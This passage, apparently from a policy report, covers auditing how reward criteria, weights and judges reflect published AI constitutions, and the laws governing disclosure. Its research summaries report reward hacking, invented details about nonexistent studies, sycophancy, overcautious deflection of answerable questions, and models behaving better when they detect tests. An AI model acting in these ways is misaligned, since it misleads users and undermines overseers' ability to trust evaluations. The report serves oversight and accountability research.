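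None of the trained policies in the table regained the untrained model's level of appropriateness. The group scores are still added together, so a good result in one group can offset failure in another, and extra material still raises the reward. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model. QA-LIGN's rule is stricter about harmlessness, because helpfulness cannot raise the reward above the harmlessness score.

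Grouping also leaves auditors with less detail. In ProRubric, the judge returns one verdict for each group, so an auditor could see from the log that a group failed but not which criterion caused it. Giving one score to the whole list leaves even less to inspect, although it did about as well on appropriateness. A developer could keep the detail by having the judge grade each criterion separately and then applying the grouping rule to the verdicts, but this would take more calls to the judge.

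The best rule also depends on the subject. On science questions, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. On creative and other writing tasks, training on an ordinary weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points. A critic who objects that a weighted sum hides critical failures therefore needs evidence from the kind of task in dispute.

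## Checking a published constitution against what the model does

A developer that gives honesty more weight may still end up with a model that breaks the developer's published principle on honesty, because a principle can be lost at any of the four steps between a constitution and a model's answers. The developer turns the constitution into criteria, a judge or head scores answers against them, the aggregation combines the scores into a reward, and training turns the reward into behavior.

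| Link | What a mismatch looks like | Record that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution to criteria | A principle has no criterion, or its criterion covers only part of it | A list that matches each clause to its criteria, with versions |
| Criteria to scores | Responses that break a criterion score well on it | Scores for responses edited to meet or break the criterion |
| Scores to reward | A response with a poor score on the principle still wins | Weights, aggregation rule and advantages |
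| Reward to behavior | Rewards rise, but the trained model breaks the principle on new prompts | Tests of the trained model, graded by people or judges that took no part in training |

### Following honesty about uncertainty through the links

Under Claude's constitution, the model should acknowledge uncertainty when it is relevant and express neither more nor less confidence than it has. Suppose a developer turns this into the criterion from the earlier log, "The response states how strong the evidence for its claims is." If a user asks about a medical study that does not exist, the model could admit that it cannot verify the study, or it could invent a trial of 40 patients and call the evidence moderate. The second response meets the criterion as written but breaks the principle. An auditor can find this gap without any scores by comparing the criterion with the principle.

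Suppose the developer adds a criterion against describing sources that the model cannot verify. The auditor can now have the judge grade both responses and check that the invented trial scores much lower on honesty. Even if it does, the reward may still favor the invention:

| | Helpfulness (0.5) | Honesty (0.3) | Harmlessness (0.2) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits it cannot verify the study | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.58 |
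| Invents a trial | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

Here the judge detected the invented trial, but helpfulness outweighed honesty. Moving about 0.043 of the weight (0.06 / (0.6 + 0.8)) from helpfulness to honesty would produce a tie. The auditor should also question the helpfulness score, since an invented trial is of little use.

If the reward does favor the honest response, the trained model may still invent studies because training included no prompts about nonexistent studies. The log would then contain no error, so only a test of the trained model would reveal the problem.

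A principle with no criterion leaves even less evidence. It has no score or weight and contributes nothing to any advantage, so an auditor who searched the log for low scores would miss the omission, but could find it in the list of clauses and criteria. Gaebler and colleagues, for example, derived items from Claude's constitution but left 240 of them out of their experiments. Other scores can still affect the behavior that the missing criterion should have governed. Without the honesty column, the invented trial above would win by 0.30 instead of 0.06.

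### Clauses that conflict or resist testing

Some principles are hard to turn into criteria because the developer wrote them to leave room for judgment. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic contrasts clear rules and decision procedures with cultivating good judgment. Its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, says that specific rules can make a model's actions more predictable and testable but can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. Anthropic uses such rules for a few high-stakes prohibitions, which it calls hard constraints. A criterion for any other principle partly reflects how the criterion's writer interprets that principle.

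A narrowly worded principle can even penalize good behavior. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman et al., 2025) tested models against their developers' published guidelines, including the Model Spec, OpenAI's counterpart to a constitution. Under one clause, the model should help prevent imminent harm by giving a disclaimer and generic advice. When a situation called for CPR, several models explained how to perform it, and the judges marked them as noncompliant. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the clause's wording. If a developer used that clause as a training criterion, the reward would discourage potentially lifesaving instructions.

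Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such problems in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values and had language models write requests that set the values in each pair against each other. Twelve models answered the requests, and a judge rated how strongly each answer favored each value on a scale from 0 to 6. In more than 70,000 scenarios, the answers diverged substantially across most of the models.

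In one scenario, a user who is about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%. Any response with a caveat would fail a criterion on following instructions, and any response without one would fail a criterion on stating uncertainty. If the constitution doesn't specify which criterion takes priority, the weights on the two criteria will determine it.

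Zhang and colleagues then had three models judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec, and took the majority verdict. In a random sample of 1,000 scenarios, the judges flagged all five answers as noncompliant or ambiguous in 1.1% of cases. In 1,000 scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly with one another, the figure was 5.1%. When five very different answers all fail, the problem may be in the document. The researchers read such cases and found contradictions between the instruction to assume the user's best intentions and restrictions on risky information. Some other answer might still comply, though, and an auditor could check by trying to write one.

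The judges also applied the same clauses differently. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of 5,000 responses, while OpenAI's o3 flagged 35.5%. Agreement among the three judges was moderate, with a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. Claude 4 Sonnet failed the response because it left out established science, while o3 passed it because it contained nothing false. A developer who trained on either judge's scores would adopt one meaning of "factual accuracy" without writing it down.

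Tests derived from the same document as the training criteria can share its mistakes. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (2026) describes debt-collection voice agents whose training examples and tests came from one specification of the legal procedure. A separate audit of the specification and its tests found 11 defects, three of which the corresponding test had failed to expose. An agent could therefore pass every test while following a faulty procedure.

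An auditor must also establish which version of the constitution the model was trained under. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), Anthropic's original research constitution had fewer than 350 words, and the company published a more substantial one in 2023 and another in 2026. A model trained under the 2023 text may break a clause that was added later.

### What single-score reward models turn out to reward

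Even when a reward model outputs only a total, researchers can test whether that total rises with the values a developer has stated.

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, examined two versions of an open-source reward model, one trained before and one after the addition of 160,800 pairs of conversations that people had judged for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo labeled every conversation for 19 features, such as harmlessness and eloquence. The researchers then fitted the rewards with a regression:

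reward = baseline for the prompt + Σ β_k × (1 if feature k is present, otherwise 0) + error

The coefficient β_k, called the feature imprint, estimates how many points a feature adds to the reward when the other labels stay the same. After training on the new data, the imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Both changes suit a developer who wants harmless answers more than elegant ones. An auditor could add a label for admitting uncertainty. A negative imprint would suggest that the reward discourages such admissions, even if no criterion mentions them.

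The same model often disagreed with the people whose choices it was trained on. The table tracks the pairs before and after training. The last column includes only the pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo's labels favored one conversation.

| Reward model before | Reward model after | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo sided with the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with people | Agreed | 48% | 86% |
| Disagreed | Agreed | 26% | 74% |
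| Disagreed | Disagreed | 18% | 34% |
| Agreed | Disagreed | 8% | 47% |

After training, the reward model preferred the conversation that people had rejected in 26% of pairs, including 8% where it had agreed with people before training. People may have chosen wrongly in some of these pairs. GPT-4 Turbo's labels showed no difference in 73% of all pairs, and where the reward model kept disagreeing with people, GPT-4 Turbo usually did too. But the two models might share a bias. Having people judge a sample of the disputed pairs again would help to separate these explanations.

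*Constitutional sensitivities of LLM reward models* measures how sensitive reward models are to written principles, such as "The AI should tell the truth". For each principle, GPT-4o-mini revised 200 responses that people had rejected so that they followed it, and the average rise in reward was the reward model's sensitivity to that principle. The principles came from a project in which about 1,000 Americans helped draft a constitution. The two reward models tested were most sensitive to telling the truth and to a vague principle about having "good qualities".

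The measurement has a serious confound, which the post acknowledges. GPT-4o-mini tends to write the kind of polished text that reward models score highly, so almost any revision raises the reward. The post also rescales the sensitivities to add up to 1, which hides how much of each comes from polish. Suppose polish adds 2 points to every revision, and one of 20 principles adds another 0.4 points while the rest add nothing. That principle's share is 2.4 / 40.4, or 5.9%, and each of the other 19 gets 5.0% even though following it has no effect on the reward. Revising the responses without naming any principle would provide a control, as would the double rewriting that Reber and colleagues used.

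Both methods test only the features or principles that someone thought to name. OpenAI's ARGO searches for the criteria instead. As Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, one language model writes candidate rubrics, and a judge uses each rubric to compare pairs of responses. The rubric earns more the closer the judge's preferences come to the reward model's, and reinforcement learning improves the next batch. The mismatch to reduce is the average of

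KL(reward model's probability of preferring response 1, judge's probability given the rubric)

KL divergence is zero when the two probabilities match. If the reward model prefers response 1 with a probability of 90%, the divergence is 0.23 for a judge at 60% and 0.01 for a judge at 85%.

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models, one that had learned from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and one that had learned from experts who knew OpenAI's policies. The first model's rubric favored a confident tone and concrete results "even if minor inaccuracies" were present, and it included possible penalties for refusing to guess. The second model's rubric penalized invented details. Honesty about uncertainty could therefore lower the reward from the first model and raise it from the second, though neither model scored such honesty separately.

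A rubric that reproduces a reward model's choices is only a hypothesis about what explains them. The best rubrics for the ordinary users' model matched its preferences in about 76% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, so much of its behavior remains unexplained. When Sodhi and colleagues fitted rubrics to the users' raw choices instead of the reward model's, accuracy fell to about 64%, probably because individual choices are noisier. Different rubrics might also fit equally well, and Sodhi and colleagues say it is unclear whether deleting an unwanted criterion from a rubric would remove the behavior from a policy trained on it. Findeis and colleagues' Inverse Constitutional AI (2024) similarly aims to compress preference data into principles.

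### Policies that learn what the reward pays for

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, studied how such preferences affect the behavior of trained models. They trained small Qwen and Llama policies with a Qwen reward model and a Llama reward model, in all four combinations. Both reward models were trained on the same pool of preference data, and both picked the better response in 79.8% of new pairs. The researchers measured quality by the average score of two larger reward models.

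The researchers borrow the economic term "rent" for reward that this standard does not support. Over a training run, they calculate

share of the gain that is rent = 1 − gain in quality score / gain in reward

with both scores on a common scale. If the reward rises by 2 and quality by 1, half of the gain is rent. After 600 training steps, the share was 41% and 43% for the Qwen policies and 61% and 66% for the Llama policies. Quality had stopped improving, but it had not collapsed, which the researchers attribute to the penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

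They then asked the policies ordinary factual questions, as well as questions about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist.

| Policy | Reward model | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before this training | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
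| Llama | Before this training | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Policies trained with the Qwen reward model invented details almost every time. Policies trained with the Llama reward model invented details far less often, but they also stopped answering most questions, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. Testing honesty about uncertainty therefore requires some questions the model can answer, because an auditor who tested only for invention would have judged the Llama-trained policies a success.

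The scores explain the split. On responses written before this training, the Qwen reward model scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above admissions of uncertainty. The Llama reward model did not score invention higher on the Qwen policy's early responses, and it later scored deflection above invention. This difference had not shown up in the two models' accuracy on ordinary pairs, which was equal.

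Sycophancy, by contrast, barely changed. Both reward models gave about the same score whether or not a response adopted a user's wrong suggestion, and the policies remained about as likely to adopt one. Wang and colleagues conclude that training pushes a policy toward faults that raise its reward, while faults that don't affect the reward persist. They suspect that sycophancy would grow if a reward model scored agreement higher. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), standard training with a reward model based on human preferences raised a Llama policy's sycophancy rate from 34.1% to 67.6%. That fits the explanation, but the results don't show how much higher that reward model scored agreement.

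Wang and colleagues also tried correcting the reward during training. They checked a random share of responses against the quality standard, replaced the reward for those responses with the quality score, and subtracted a fine for large amounts of rent. When they checked a larger share, they made the fine proportionally smaller. With 20% of responses checked and a small fine, the trained models' answers beat the starting model's in 71.4% of comparisons, compared with 67.2% with 2% checked and a large fine, and 66.6% with no checks. A developer with a limited budget for trustworthy grading would therefore do better to check many responses with a small fine than a few with a large one.

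These policies had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, and two reward models served as the standard of quality. The invention results depend less on those reward models, because a separate judge labeled the answers and a manual check of 50 labels found one borderline error.

### Testing behavior without seeing the rewards

Outsiders can test a model against its published constitution without knowing its rewards. For SpecEval, Ahmed and colleagues turned 118 statements from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google documents into 2,360 prompts and tested 16 models. Their main measure is how often a developer's models satisfy that developer's own statements, as scored by a judge model from the same developer. Anthropic's models did so 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. Each company was tested against its own document, so these figures don't rank the companies' honesty. A developer with vague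 or easy statements would score better than one with demanding statements.

Later tests put models under more pressure. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* split Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and the Model Spec into 197. An AI agent then tried to provoke violations over long conversations, and a further step checked the flagged violations against the document. Violation rates fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2. The remaining faults included invented figures with false precision, which failed to be honest about uncertainty.

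*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own test, which uses 596 prompts to cover 225 clauses of the Model Spec, fewer than three per clause on average. Each prompt has a short rubric that explains what would count as compliance. GPT-5 Thinking grades each response from 1 to 7, and only 6 and 7 count as compliant. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Guo and Wolfe caution that some of the rise reflects changes OpenAI made to the Model Spec after training the older models.

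By this measure, GPT-4o failed 28% of everyday prompts, although the adversarial test found a violation rate of only 11.7%. The difference probably comes from the grading, since everyday prompts are unlikely to be harder than adversarial ones. Guo and Wolfe's test fails a mediocre answer, while the adversarial test counts only confirmed violations, so an adherence rate is hard to interpret without its grading rule.

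Anthropic also tests its own models. According to the summary *Constitutional Adherence*, its test of Claude Mythos Preview covered 40 areas of the constitution, with about 1,000 conversations per model. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the conversations on 15 dimensions from −3 to +3. Mythos Preview scored +1.36 on honesty, and every model scored close to zero on hard constraints. A zero can mean that a conversation never touched on the principle or that the model handled it competently but unremarkably, so an auditor cannot tell from these scores whether the prohibitions held under pressure.

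In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 adhered to its constitution better than Sonnet 4.6 and hallucinated markedly less. In July, it described Claude Opus 5's adherence as particularly high. But Sonnet 5 also remarked significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than with real users. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier assessment, argues that Anthropic underestimates this effect. It adds that most of the evaluators came from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

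### What per-principle scores add to behavioral tests

Behavioral tests are better evidence than per-principle reward scores of whether a model follows its constitution. They also cover clauses the developer wrote no criterion for. Rising scores can mislead. In the MetaRubric experiments, the reward rose while independent graders found the responses getting worse.

Behavioral tests are much less useful for identifying causes. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* acknowledges that outsiders cannot tell whether violation rates fell because of training on the specifications, general improvements or models recognizing the tests. Ahmed and colleagues describe an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic, contrary to the Model Spec. OpenAI blamed poorly weighted feedback signals, but users who saw the sycophancy could not check that explanation. With the separate scores and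 weights, an auditor could have recomputed the rewards under the old and new weights to see whether the change made flattering responses outscore others.

The cause of a fault matters because the wrong fix can make it worse. Suppose a model invents studies. If the judge gives those answers high scores for honesty, raising the weight on honesty would reward invention more strongly. If the judge scores honesty correctly but helpfulness outweighs it, raising the weight on honesty would help. The model's behavior can look identical in both cases.

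Some of this diagnosis doesn't require per-principle scores. Wang and colleagues found the preference for invented details by comparing total rewards, and could have done so before training the policies. SEAL and ARGO also work with a single total. Access to the reward model is therefore useful even when it has no separate heads. Separate scores also let auditors tell a bad score from a bad weight.

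An auditor with limited access could first test the model's behavior against every clause, then ask for the criteria, scores and weights behind the clauses the model breaks. The auditor should also request them for a random sample of the clauses the model appears to follow, in case it behaved well only because it detected the test.

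## Who can demand the records and who must answer for them

A developer can usually refuse an auditor's request for criteria, scores and weights, and it can also publish them and ignore every question that follows. In either case, nobody has held the developer to account, even if its records are readable.

### Who owes an explanation to whom

Under Bovens's definition, a forum holds a developer to account only if the developer could face consequences, even if the forum never imposes any. A developer that could face none is only volunteering information.

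The developer's obligation to explain itself can be informal or even self-imposed, as in a voluntary audit. The forum that hears the explanation doesn't need its own power to punish. Many ombudsmen can only expose mismanagement and recommend changes, but a parliament can then put pressure on those responsible. A nonprofit that audited reward logs could have a similar effect if a regulator or a large customer acted on its findings.

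Bovens classes public consultation as participation rather than accountability, because accountability concerns conduct that has already happened. About 1,000 Americans, for example, helped draft a constitution before anyone trained a model on it. If a principle the public chose then received a weight of only 0.1, someone would still have to explain why.

The developer has the most to answer for, since it chose the criteria, the weights, the aggregation rule and the judge. If a gating network set the weights, the developer can still explain which preference data it used and why it based the weights on that data.

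Human raters can answer to the developer for following their instructions, but not for the weight given to honesty, which they may never see. A judge model can't face consequences, even though it can generate a reason for its score, so the developer has to answer for choosing it, testing it and using its grades. If another company supplies the judge, that company could reasonably answer for changing it without notice.

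Users are affected by the results but have little power to ask about them. Someone who received the false answer about green tea can't see the log, and nobody could trace that one answer to a particular update. A regulator or consumer group that collected many complaints about false answers would have a stronger case for demanding the honesty scores.

### What an auditor can learn at each level of access

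*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, auditors choose inputs and see only the outputs. White-box access includes the model's parameters and internal numbers. Outside-the-box access covers surrounding information, such as documentation, training data and internal test results. Published weights and training logs belong in this last group.

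The table applies these ideas to the three audit questions. Each row includes the access in the rows above it.

| Access | Which principle drove a training signal? | Can a critic contest the weight? | Does behavior match the constitution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model outputs only | Unknown | No, because the weight is unknown | Tests can show this, but rarely why a fault arose |
| Published criteria and weights | Unknown, because the scores are missing | Partly, because the critic can't calculate effective weights | The auditor can also find clauses with no criterion |
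| Sampled logs | Known for the sampled updates, if the scores fit their labels | Yes, and the critic can count the decisions a new weight would reverse | The auditor can also see whether rewards favored a fault |
| Full access to the reward model | As above, and the auditor can test the scores | Yes, and the critic can score new responses under other weights | The auditor can also tell a bad score from a bad weight |

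Even full access to the reward model is no substitute for retraining the policy with a different weight.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests cover too few of the possible inputs and offer little help in finding the cause of a failure. Developers who know the tests can also change a model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. A language model's own explanations don't solve these problems, because they often don't match how the model reached its answers.

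Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because it is relatively cheap, protects proprietary technology, and lets auditors use the same test after a developer changes its training methods. They also consider its evidence more conclusive, since an observed output definitely came from the system. They accept that black-box access cannot reveal developers' intentions or show whether developers followed good practice, but they think full access to the training process is often unnecessary.

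Per-principle scores allow a compromise between these positions. An auditor who can submit responses to the reward model and read the separate scores can run deletion tests and double rewrites without seeing any parameters. Comparing the directions of different heads requires the parameters but is less informative than editing responses.

Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a statistical test of a claim, much as a court starts from a presumption and asks one side to disprove it. Suppose a developer claims that honesty had a weight of 0.3 in every reward. If a fraction p of the log entries contradict the claim, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of n is

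1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of the log's entries are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If 0.1% are wrong, the chance is only 26%. The auditor has to draw the sample, because a developer who drew it could leave out the bad entries. A developer could also invent a consistent log, so the auditor should rescore some of the sampled responses with the reward model.

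Who has the burden of proof matters most when records are missing. A developer benefits from keeping no log if the auditor has to disprove its claim, but it has a reason to keep one if it must prove the claim itself, because a missing log would then count against it.

### Trade secrets, leaks and gaming

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access to these records. Criteria may have taken months to refine, logs may contain users' private messages, and a leaked reward model would help competitors. The weights used to combine the scores, such as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, are much less sensitive, so the reasons for withholding the criteria or logs do not justify withholding the weights.

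Limited access can still expose more than a developer intended. A head like ArmoRM's has one coefficient for each of the 4,096 numbers that represent a response. An auditor who saw those numbers and the exact honesty scores for 4,096 sufficiently varied responses could solve for every coefficient. Casper and colleagues warn about this kind of reconstruction and propose a process in which developers can object to particular requests and have someone rule on their objections.

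They also describe ways to inspect a system without taking a copy. Auditors could write tests on a mock version of the model and data, then submit them to run on the real ones, or they could work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to nuclear facilities. Financial auditors handle confidential records under contracts and professional rules that make them liable for leaks.

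Keeping the criteria secret does little to prevent gaming during training, since a policy can exploit a criterion it has never read if doing so earns reward. The policy in the RLBFF experiments, for example, never saw the criterion that determined its reward. Publishing the auditor's test prompts and edited responses would be riskier, because a developer could train on them. It would therefore be sensible to publish the criteria and keep the tests private. Criteria for dangerous subjects may need redactions, since a list of what the developer checks could help someone find what it doesn't check.

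### Reward Reports

A public document could also explain why a developer chose its weights. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposed that, before deploying a system, designers document what it optimizes. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues developed this into a document that designers keep updating after deployment.

A Reward Report has six sections, covering the system's basic details, its goals, its relationship to institutions and users, its implementation, its evaluation and its maintenance. One of its questions is whether the designers scaled several terms to make a single objective and, if so, how they chose the scaling. For the example with responses A and B, the designers would have to give the weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and explain why they chose them.

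Other questions cover what the designers monitor but leave out of the reward, and why. A developer with no criterion for sycophancy would have to explain that omission, which would not appear in a log of scores. The report also covers whether users can contest decisions and which events would trigger a new version, such as a demand for an audit from a group with the power to require one.

The changelog records each update to the criteria, with its date and the reason for it. This would be particularly useful for systems like MetaRubric, whose criteria change during training, because a critic could ask why a criterion became more lenient without first having to discover that it had.

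Gilbert and colleagues wrote a sample report for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, released in August 2022, with help from the chatbot's designers. The researchers raised questions such as how often Meta would retrain the model, what outputs would make Meta take it offline and who could veto its operation.

A Reward Report can't show which principle decided a particular comparison, because it describes the reward rule but not the individual scores. It also depends on the designers to describe their own work honestly. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) points to the section on how a system will remain accountable to outside groups, but a designer can complete that section without giving those groups any power.

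### What current law requires

Three US states have passed similar laws that require developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The laws cover developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also arise in one of a few ways, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control.

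None of the three acts requires developers to publish reward criteria, principle weights or training logs. They mention reinforcement learning only when explaining how to count computing power. Their term "model weight" means a parameter inside the model, not the weight given to a principle such as honesty.

California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. They may redact trade secrets, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows and keep the unredacted text for five years.

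The governor signed amendments to New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), allows the attorney general to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Individuals cannot sue under the act, but they keep their rights under other laws. The act also creates an office that may consider further reporting requirements to promote safety and transparency. That office might be able to ask for reward records without a new law if it could connect the records to the act's purpose.

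Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits when its governor signed the requirement into law on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits begin in 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on site and take no notes.

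This power could sometimes cover reward records. If a developer's framework relied on a harmlessness reward to stop a model from helping with weapons, an auditor could argue that the criteria and scores were necessary to check the framework. The same argument would not work for the green tea answer, because exaggerating the evidence for a health claim is not a catastrophic risk as the act defines it.

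The Illinois auditor is also less independent than a public inspector. Cen and Alur reserve the term "third-party auditor" for someone the audited organization did not hire, but under the Illinois act the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The act forbids either party to have a financial interest in the other and bars payments that depend on the audit's result. The public receives a summary and a redacted report, and any working papers that reach the state are exempt from its freedom of information law.

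The European Union's rules come closest to covering rewards. Annex XI of the AI Act (European Union, 2024) requires providers of general-purpose models to document their training methods, their key design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". A full answer for a model trained on per-principle scores would have to mention the principles and how the provider combined them, but the annex doesn't specifically require the criteria, weights or logs.

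The answer can be very general. The form for this documentation, as reproduced by Dastra, a compliance software company, recommends about 400 words on training. Its sample answer describes training a model on human preferences for 10 epochs, or passes through the data, to align it with human values. An auditor could not learn from this how much honesty counted in the training. According to the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, providers supply the information intended for regulators only when the EU's AI Office requests it.

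The form is part of a voluntary code of practice that providers can follow to show that they comply with the act. The code also asks providers of the most advanced models to describe how they intend those models to behave. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, lists the principles a model should follow and how it should prioritize different principles and instructions. Such a ranking could still differ from the weights used in training. For example, a document might rank honesty above helpfulness while the reward gives helpfulness more weight.

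The European Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It could use an information request to ask how a provider weighted its rewards. It is less clear whether access to a model includes the separate reward model that helped train it.

### What leading developers disclose

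Neither Anthropic's constitution nor OpenAI's Model Spec states the weights in a training reward. No leading developer appears to publish the full reward criteria, weights or training logs for its main commercial models.

Research systems such as ArmoRM and QA-LIGN are much more open. The ARGO rubrics that OpenAI researchers published only approximate two of the company's reward models.

Companies sometimes explain their failures, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's sycophancy. OpenAI gave a reason for its conduct, as Bovens requires, but outsiders had no formal way to demand the weights behind it.

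### False assurance and blame

Published scores could make a flawed system look well tested. A graph of rising honesty scores is more persuasive than a promise, even if the responses are getting worse, as happened in the MetaRubric experiments.

Expert tools can mislead too. By default, the software in *reward-lens* represents ArmoRM's overall reward as the average direction of its 19 heads, but ArmoRM's gating network weights those heads differently for every prompt. An auditor who relied on that default would study a different reward from the one ArmoRM gives.

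A developer can also use a formula to avoid blame, by saying that response A had the higher weighted sum without explaining why someone gave honesty a weight of only 0.3. The New York act lets developers argue that another person, entity or "factor" was responsible for a harm, and a developer might point to a judge's error or a fitted weight. To make this harder, the log could record who approved each criterion, weight and judge, and why. Illinois auditors will already have to assess how developers assign responsibility to senior staff.

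Specific records can reduce the risk of false assurance because they are easier to prove wrong. Almost any evidence is compatible with "We train for honesty," but a claim that the honesty score falls by at least 0.20 when a response loses its caveat would be disproved if a tester found a drop of only 0.06. This works only if outsiders can run the test. Average scores published without the responses, criteria or access to the reward model are the most likely to give false assurance, because they look precise and outsiders can't check them.

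A developer may face no penalty under the three state acts even if an auditor uses the log to prove its claim false. The acts prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with a developer's own framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A false claim about the weight given to honesty in ordinary medical answers would usually fall outside those prohibitions.
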